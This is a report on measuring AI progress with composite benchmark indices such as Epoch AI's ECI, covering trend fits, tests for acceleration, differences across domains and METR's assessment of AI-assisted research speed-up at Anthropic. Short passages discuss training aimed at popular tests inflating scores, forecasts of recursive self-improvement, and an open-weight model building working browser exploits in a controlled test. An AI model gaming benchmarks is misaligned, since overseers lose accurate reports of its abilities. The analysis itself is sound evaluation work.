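The version with a single capability scale leaves out the eight benchmarks that are easy for people. Most people score nearly 100% on abstract puzzles and close to guessing on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. On a single scale, whoever ranked higher would be expected to do better on every test. The lab therefore also fitted a version with four separate skills, which was much better at predicting scores withheld from the fitting. Models differ from one another in the same way, though less sharply, so a single capability number always depends partly on which skills the benchmarks cover.

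## Growth, jumps and acceleration in the composite indices

Analysts can measure progress by fitting a line over time to the best models' scores on a single capability scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits one to the models that set a record when they were released. Their capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. One of the paper's units is worth about 24 points on the ECI scale, so the rate is equivalent to 13 ECI points a year.

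The choice of benchmarks had a modest effect on this figure. The researchers dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the model 100 times, which gave a median rate of 0.54 and a 95% range from 0.43 to 0.64. The start date mattered more, as adding the sparse results from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

Epoch AI reports separate rates for two kinds of model. The record among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Among other models it rose by 6 points a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The two lines rest on only 13 and 10 record-setting models. Some of their scores, as of 1 September 2026, were:

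| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

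Epoch AI starts its trend line with GPT-4 because it considers GPT-4 the first true frontier model in the data. LLaMA-65B came out 18 days earlier and scores 16 points lower. Starting at LLaMA-65B would wrongly count that gap as frontier progress and make the early trend look much steeper.

No model in the September data scored higher than Claude Fable 5, although the trend line had reached 165 by then. The fit uses only record-setting models, so a long gap between records does not lower the measured rate until the next record is set. GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested that month, later received a score of 166, almost exactly on the line. For a model released in mid-November 2026, the line gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from Epoch AI of 164 to 174, so a score in that range would not be evidence of a new trend.

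### Revisions to past scores

New data can change the order of models that nobody has retested. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, at 153.3 to 153.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 140.5 to 143.0, equal to about two months of frontier growth. Some of these differences come from method, because the earlier analysis also included models from before 2023 with as few as three scores.

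A revision of 2.5 points hardly affects a growth rate measured over two years. Over six months, it changes the rate by 5 points a year, more than a third of the trend, so tests for recent acceleration are much more sensitive to revisions. These tests also rely on the newest models, whose scores are the least settled.

The rates of 14 and 6 points predate Epoch AI's switch to the Bayesian method that Barry describes. Under that method, as Tim H objects, scores depend on how Epoch AI treats perfect results, and strong recent models have more of those than older ones. Comparing the 14-point trend with a score from the new version could therefore make a change of method look like a change in progress.

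### A year's growth in model gaps and time horizons

Fourteen points, a year's growth at the faster rate, is the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take 20 months at that rate and four years at 6 points a year. It took 29 months because the period included both rates of growth.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by 1.0 units, compared with 0.6 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people found GPT-5 the smaller advance. The paper suggests that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the total gain less visible, but cautions that GPT-3's score is based on little data. It also converts gaps between developers into time. Its top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of frontier growth.

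For time horizons, the paper fits this formula, with C as capability and the result in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

A rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so it doubles every 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives around five months, but the calculation in a footnote gives four. Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points equal one doubling gives a similar result: the time horizon grows sevenfold a year at 14 points a year, and 2.3-fold at 6 points. METR's direct measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, imply faster growth, with a doubling about every 3.6 months.

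The researchers fitted the formula to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The R² of 0.85 is high but still allows large errors on individual models. For the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the formula gives 8 minutes, while METR measured 19 minutes, with an interval from 9 to 34. For GPT-5, it gives three hours, against a measured 2.3 hours at a lower reasoning setting. The formula is safer for describing a trend than for predicting what the next model can do.

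Time horizons may also misstate the pace of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range from GPT-4 until about the end of 2024. If Fithian is right, a given gain in ability lengthened time horizons more in that period than it did afterwards, so the later acceleration in time horizons understates the acceleration in ability.

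The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, which would change the doubling time.

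### How quickly growth uses up a benchmark

Growth rates and benchmark slopes together give an expected useful life. In the ECI's equation, a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% while its capability rises by 2 ln(4)/α points, where α is the benchmark's slope. If the frontier gains g points a year, the crossing takes

time = 2 ln(4) / (αg) ≈ 2.77 / (αg) years

ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the steep and shallow examples from the previous section, give these times:

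| | Points from 20% to 80% | At 14 points a year | At 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep benchmark (ARC-AGI) | 13 | 11 months | 2.2 years |
| Shallow benchmark (WeirdML) | 35 | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |

Faster growth alone shortens every benchmark's life by the same factor, 2.3 here. Benchmark design has a slightly larger effect, since a shallow benchmark lasts longer at the fast rate than a steep one does at the slow rate. A fall in typical lifetimes could therefore come from a change in the kinds of benchmarks people build.

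Benchmarks remain informative at scores somewhat outside the 20–80% range. At 14 index points a year, scores would take two years to rise from 5% to 95% on the steep benchmark and a little over five years on the shallow one.

Scores on FrontierMath rose from about 2% to 94% in at most 22 months. If the composite index rose 14 points a year, that would require a slope of at least 0.26, steeper than ARC-AGI's 0.21. FrontierMath may be that steep, but models may also have improved faster at mathematics than in general. The June 2026 corrections to the test also contributed a little to the rise.

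### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that ECI slopes are meaningless in isolation, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for such a change by fitting two straight lines to the frontier, using a program to select the date of the break. The selected date was April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the paper's threshold of 2 for an acceleration.

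The researchers tested the method on simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. In some simulations, the growth rate of capability suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. Noise was the main obstacle. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, while it made little difference whether growth had risen twofold or eightfold.

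In other simulated histories, where growth never changed, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, even if the method never misses one. That would raise a 50% probability of acceleration to only 72%. The paper recommends using the method to flag cases for closer study.

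Epoch AI tested whether two lines fit the record better than one, using data up to December 2025. The data covered 149 models over four years, 17 of which set records. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the break, though not overwhelmingly. One implied odds of about 6 to 1 for the break, assuming even odds beforehand. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one had a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

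The paper's two rates convert to 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points a year, very close to Epoch AI's. The agreement is weak confirmation because both analyses use the same collection of scores. If newer benchmarks in that collection exaggerate gains, as Lewis's suspicion about a change in the mix of tests would imply, both analyses will contain the same error.

Epoch AI had earlier compared a line with one bend only with a straight line, but progress might instead have sped up gradually. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested eight curves: a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and five curves that steepen over time. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated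 the process. Fitting noise in past data usually makes predictions worse, so a flexible curve gains no advantage from it in this test.

| Measure | What it covers | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Strong |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | Mostly software tasks | Strong |
| Combined maths index | FrontierMath, school contests and other maths tests | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | None |

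Across the three measures that sped up, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to other models predicted best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other line. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't establish the exact shape of the growth.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best, and there are two plausible explanations. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If that explains the result, the acceleration is narrower than the ECI suggests. The record also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. If that is why no break was found, the WeirdML results are weak evidence for or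 against acceleration.

The three positive results are also less independent than they look. The ECI and the maths index share FrontierMath and other tests, and all three measures lean towards easily checked work in mathematics and programming. Their agreement makes chance a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out an artefact common to all three.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly checked for one such artefact, training aimed at popular tests. It compared benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with benchmarks that no leading developer had reported. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, equal to between two and three months of progress, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The comparison shows that such training had not raised scores by much overall, but it does not test whether the gap had grown since 2024, which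 would create a false acceleration.

More frequent releases can also make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose a developer's internal models improve by one point a month. If it releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average three months old. Switching to monthly releases cuts that average to half a month, which raises the public frontier by an extra 2.5 points even though research is no faster. More frequent releases also add data points to the recent period, giving it more weight in a fit. Epoch AI repeated its comparison with daily values, drawing straight lines between successive records, and reached the same broad conclusions.

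### Separating a jump from a faster slope

A new method can raise capability once, make it grow faster from then on, or do both. Epoch AI's two trend lines can be used to roughly separate these effects. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini and o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. The jump is the difference of 4.7 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

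By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the old trend would have reached about 144. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that 18-point difference, and the steeper slope for the rest. The jump alone would have put the frontier near 148, slightly below GPT-5's score.

This split also helps explain why the estimated bend, in April 2024, came five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the bend ends in August 2024, but the April date is compatible with a change that began in September. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so the fit could not include a sudden jump. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the old trend in February 2024, so a fit with joined lines will tend to put the bend several months before a jump.

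Reasoning training may not be the only cause of the change. At around the same time, developers also began using more reinforcement learning and letting models do more computation for each answer. Epoch AI also warns that its classification does not cleanly separate reasoning models from others.

Scores on single tests jump far more than the index does. In December 2024, the trend for reasoning models was at an ECI of about 141, which corresponds to an expected score of 29% on ARC-AGI. OpenAI's early version of o3 scored 76%. On the curve relating ECI to ARC-AGI scores, 76% is equivalent to an ECI of 151, which the trend did not reach until the end of August 2025, eight months later.

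An index smooths out such jumps if they come at different times, as in this invented case of four tests.

| | Start | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Test B | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Test C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Test D | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Average | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |

If four tests each jump 60 points in a different quarter and otherwise stay flat, their average rises 15 points every quarter. The ECI does not use a plain average, but combining many tests has a similar effect. The index can therefore rise smoothly even when what models can do changes abruptly. In this example, someone whose work resembles the last test to jump would notice no improvement for the first nine months.

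If all four tests had jumped in the same quarter, the average would have jumped too. The 4.7-point jump of 2024 therefore means more than a jump of the same size in implied capability on one benchmark, because a jump that still shows after averaging must have affected many tests at once.

The ECI frontier rose in 12 steps between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, which averaged 2.2 points and ranged from 0.3 to 6.0. Yet no record was more than 2.2 points, or about eight weeks of growth, from the straight trend line. A three-point gain over the previous record is therefore ordinary, and only the new model's distance from the line could suggest a change in the trend.

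### Anthropic's slope ratio and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic looks for acceleration in AECI, its internal version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company fits one straight line to scores before a break and another to scores after it, then compares their slopes. A slope ratio of 2 would mean that capability grew twice as fast after the break as before it.

Anthropic reported that the line through its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months before the line would have reached that score. A single model cannot show whether the slope has changed, because the ratio of the new slope to the old one depends on where the break is placed. The table assumes that capability followed the old line exactly until the break.

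| Break before Mythos Preview | Slope after the break | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 points a year | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 25 points a year | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 19 points a year | 1.4 |

Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model released later, was only 1.0 point above the old line. It was not in the calculation because it did not set a record, but its score is evidence against a speed-up that lifted every new Anthropic model equally.

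By the autumn Anthropic had more models, and METR examined whether progress had accelerated, with access to the company's internal data. EconoTimes summarises the results in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's central estimate of 1.9 had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, the lowest of which would be hard to distinguish from no acceleration. METR also judged more broadly that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

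METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, again with wide uncertainty. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. METR added that the estimate could have been inflated by overfitting to benchmarks or by Anthropic's comparatively slow growth in earlier years, since a low starting slope raises the ratio.

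Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. The graph was published, however, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it under different assumptions and found that a jump at the Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the points well. dprkay accepts METR's argument that a jump alone doesn't fit, so the dispute is over how much of the 1.9 figure to count as a lasting change in speed.

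Mowshowitz (2026) goes further than METR's estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development, less than a year away. A slope ratio is poor support for that conclusion because it compares two constant rates, and extending the faster one gives steady growth. Predicting ever faster growth requires a reason to expect the slope to keep rising, such as the feedback from AI-assisted research that METR was trying to measure.

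METR has also developed a composite measure called MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe the modelling in an appendix to their November update, which covers public models and so doesn't depend on one developer's internal scores.

### One speed-up reaching developers at different times

The public frontier shows little sign of a second acceleration in late 2025. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. But if the break is placed at GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5, the rate increases 1.4 times, from 12.8 to 18.2 points a year. GPT-5 Pro was the record-setting model furthest below the trend line, so starting from it makes later growth look fast.

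In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with an explanation for the mismatch. On this account, each developer sped up once, by about a factor of two. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and pulled ahead, so its trend became the industry's. Anthropic caught up after speeding up in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had doubled the rate of progress a second time, the frontier should now be growing about four times as fast as before 2024, which it is not. Anthropic might instead have received the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had received a year earlier.

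Epoch AI's September scores partly support this. The rates below use only the first and last models in each period, so they are rougher than rates from a fitted line.

| Developer | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 – August 2024) | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5 (September 2024 – August 2025) | 14.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (August 2025 – April 2026) | 16.5 |
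| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February 2024 – September 2025) | 12.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (September 2025 – June 2026) | 22.4 |

Anthropic's rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.7 after September 2025, while OpenAI's barely changed. This is some evidence against the view that coding agents caused the acceleration, because OpenAI's researchers had capable agents too. However, Anthropic may have used agents better, or OpenAI may have kept its best models internal.

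Other figures fit nostalgebraist's account less well. OpenAI's rate far more than doubled because it started so low, although GPT-4's wide interval makes that early rate very uncertain. Anthropic gained 7.5 points in the four months to February 2025 with its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its growth then slowed to about 9 points a year until Claude Sonnet 4.5. If reasoning training also caused the later acceleration, its effect must have come in two stages.

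The frontier can accelerate even when no developer has sped up. Suppose one developer scores 140 and gains 8 points a year, while another scores 130 and gains 14. The second takes the lead after 20 months, and the frontier's growth then rises from 8 to 14 points a year.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), finds the same effect in revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. For example, if Anthropic starts with a tenth of the two companies' combined revenue and grows 10-fold a year while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold, 5.1-fold and 6.6-fold in successive years. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep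 up its pace once it makes up most of the total, in which case the industry as a whole would have accelerated even though Anthropic had not.

How long the faster growth lasts depends on its cause. A developer that uses little compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount much faster than its total training compute, but only for a while. In a hypothetical case where reinforcement learning starts at 5% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows threefold, it would take up the whole total in two and a half years. After that it could grow no faster than the total, and gains that came from its rapid expansion should slow. The index shows no such slowdown so far, as GPT-6 Astra's score was still on the trend two years after the first reasoning models, but two years is too short to reach the limit in this example.

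## Unequal progress across mathematics, coding and other domains

If a composite index rises by 14 points a year, models may be improving at about that pace in every field, or fast gains in some fields may be offsetting slow gains in others.

Correlations between benchmarks seem to be evidence of even progress across domains. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations among 17 benchmarks, using only pairs with at least five models in common. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. The median was 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (A methods note on the same page counts 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, presumably by mistake.) A model's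 rank in mathematics is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

People chose those four categories by hand. *A fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* instead groups benchmarks by which models do well on them, starting from Epoch AI's data on 577 models and 50 benchmarks. With this method, GeoGuessr, a game of working out where a photograph was taken, could be grouped with tests of general knowledge or tests of vision.

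### Why tests can agree on ranks but not on speed

Rank correlation ignores the size of gains. In this invented example, the two tests rank four successive models identically, so their correlation is 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Total rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5% | 30% | 70% | 95% | 5.9 |
| Video | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% | 0.24 |

High correlations can also come from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two developers each release one model a year for three years, and every model beats all of the previous year's models on both a mathematics test and a coding test. One developer always leads in mathematics and the other in coding, so the two tests rank each year's pair of models in opposite orders. The rank correlation across all six models is still 0.83, higher than Epoch AI's median.

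Epoch AI gives the real example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other tests. Small samples also add noise. With five models in common, two unrelated tests would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs of tests is less noisy, but it still measures only how well tests agree on the order of models.

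### The general factor and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. One component captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so Burnham treats it as general capability.

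The next component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with random data. Its weights were positive for tests in which a model carries out office tasks or operates a computer, and negative for FrontierMath Tier 4 and two vision tests, one using videos and the other simple physics puzzles. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham links this "Claudiness" to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, although the heaviest weights are on office and computer tasks.

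Many scores were missing, and Burnham filled each gap using the five most similar models. This probably makes the general component look somewhat stronger, because the filled-in scores follow patterns already in the data. The analysis describes differences between models, so it does not measure how fast each field has improved.

Burnham offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds unless developers stopped investing in one field. In the contingent world, progress in that field would then stall while other fields kept improving.

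Burnham considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence. But this spending is not decisive, because training on that data might also improve unrelated skills.

### Four skills instead of one

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-skill version of the ECI gives each model four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, a guessing floor g and four positive weights a₁ to a₄, which determine how much each skill counts:

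expected score = g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

A strong skill can make up for a weak one in this sum. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all of its skills at once, but the fit did not converge.

The lab named the skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
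| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, visual physics puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, biology and chemistry exams | Probably above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unknown, as no frontier model has taken the main tests |

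This version predicts withheld scores better than a single scale does, by about 30 times the standard error of the difference. The skills also do not match the usual subject labels. Mathematics falls under the same skill as chemistry, and software repair under the same skill as freelance projects.

The four skills are measured in different units, so their slopes do not show which is growing fastest. Progress on each can instead be compared with the performance of human groups. If recent trends continue, the lab expects models to match a domain expert in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and a committee of experts in agentic capabilities by mid-2027. Both dates depend on sparse human scores and have wide uncertainty intervals.

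They also depend on the lab's assumption that each release in a family, such as Claude Opus, improves on the one before, and improves more after a longer gap. Data can override this assumption, but when a new release has few results for a skill, some of its apparent progress on that skill comes from the assumption. The lab needed it because without it, repeated runs produced different versions of the four skills.

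### Indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI defines its domain indices by subject rather than by statistical patterns. When Lee compared the leading models in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of growth in the frontier score on the general index.

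General and domain scores should come from the same release of the index. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra's general score had risen to 169 by late October. Subtracting that from its September mathematics score would cut its apparent advantage in mathematics from four points to one, with no change in its mathematics results.

A domain score can also rest on very few tests. Epoch AI estimates the score's uncertainty interval by repeatedly drawing a random sample from the model's results in that domain, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score. If a model has only two results, half of these samples will contain the same result twice, so the interval is a rough guide.

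Epoch AI warns that its domain indices cannot show whether mathematics or software has improved faster over the long term. An invented case illustrates why:

- Mathematical skill grows by 28 points a year and general capability by 14. Each point of mathematical skill adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success on a mathematics benchmark, so the log-odds rise by 2.8 a year.
- The general fit matches this rise to 14 points of general capability and gives the benchmark a slope of 2.8 / 14 = 0.2.
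- The mathematics index uses that slope to convert log-odds back into points, and 2.8 / 0.2 = 14. Mathematics appears to grow at the same rate as everything else.

The extra speed is now included in the benchmark's slope, but an analyst could not infer it from the slope alone, because a benchmark whose questions are about equally hard also has a steep slope.

Changes in one developer's strengths are easier to detect than changes across the field, because benchmark slopes depend on many developers' models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude have scored higher in software than overall. Earlier models were clearly weaker in mathematics, but the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. Anthropic's models seem to have caught up with other models in mathematics,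 regardless of how fast the field as a whole has progressed.

The cybersecurity index needed a separate fit because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI added 34 of them and refitted everything with its older, non-Bayesian method. These are some of the scores Mantell and Stewart give.

| Model | Released (2026) | Cybersecurity index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
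| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 171 |

The index rose 14 points in about six months from GPT-5.4 to Astra, twice the usual pace of the general index. Measured from Mythos Preview, it rose six points in five months, close to the usual pace. Some scores are based on only a few tests, so the table is weak evidence that cybersecurity has advanced unusually fast.

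Delays in months are easier to compare across fields than points are, because a point on one index need not equal a point on another. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses this measure for models that anyone can download. The best of them, GLM-5.3, scores 160, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An analyst could calculate the same delay in mathematics and compare the two.

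### One pair of models across different kinds of task

Comparing the same two models on several tests holds the time between releases constant. GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index in September. The table divides Astra's log-odds gain on each of three tests by those four points. The computer-use scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the business-workflow scores from Artificial Analysis (2026).

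| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in log-odds | Rise per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup (unfamiliar games) | 8% | 62.7% | 2.96 | 0.74 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 60% | 69% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The computer-use gain is about as large as expected on a shallow benchmark such as WeirdML, whose slope is also 0.08. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 is several times the gain expected even on ARC-AGI-1, which is a steep benchmark. Either ARC-AGI-3 is extremely steep or Astra improved much more at such games than in general.

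Scores on OSWorld 2.0 also don't reflect gains in speed. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. Win rates at base difficulty on Slay the Spire, another test that requires clicking on the screen, rose steeply in 2026, so progress in computer use has not been slow on every test.

Results on work that needs judgement are mixed. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis rated Astra about 90 Elo points above GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to win 63% of direct comparisons. Its analysis improved, but its presentation got worse. Presentation is the closest of these measures to writing, but it covers only work documents. Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work, the leading closed models were best at well-defined coding and data analysis and weakest at tasks such as designing informative experiments. Hong (2026),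 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that newer models still fell short of the employee standard in November. Low scores on such work show that models are not yet good enough, but without earlier scores for comparison, they do not show that progress is slow.

There is less evidence on how quickly models have recently improved at vision and robotics. Burnham's 2025 analysis found Claude models relatively weak on visual tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements and mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", but does not give a rate to compare with the gains in mathematics.

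### Checkable answers, effort and the supply of tests

A common explanation for uneven progress is that models get more practice in reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically. This fits the rapid rise in FrontierMath scores and the weak results on open-ended research, which a program cannot easily grade.

Automatic checking does not explain why Claude was long stronger in software and weaker in mathematics, since programs can check answers in both. Differences in developers' effort explain that pattern better. Programs can also score WeirdML's tasks, yet its index showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers had not trained models for its unusual conditions.

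Some of the contrast in raw scores is meaningless because the starting points differ. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 6% to 98% or more in about 14 months. A computer-use test on which models already score 66% has no room for a gain of that size. Converting scores to log-odds removes this limit but not the differences in slope between tests. Models may also have started with more relevant knowledge in some fields, because pretraining data contain far more mathematics and code than records of robots handling objects.

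The supply of benchmarks affects which differences in progress are visible. Epoch AI has ready-made indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which all have many automatically scored tests. In other fields, a few difficult tests may represent a wide range of work. Burnham also suspects that tests on which the best models do poorly get the most attention, which would make the remaining weaknesses easier to notice than the gains.

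The effects of developers' effort and automatic checking are hard to separate, because developers have good reason to invest where training works best. Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual task that is absent from their training data and seeing whether scores still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Developers could run a cleaner experiment by spending the same amount on training for two tasks, only one of which can be checked automatically, and comparing the gains on new examples of each.

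## How benchmark scores and indices relate to training compute

Developers can raise scores by using more training compute, or by using better methods and data with the same compute. To separate these effects, researchers fit curves that relate scores to the number of operations in a model's training run.

### Two regressions from 2024

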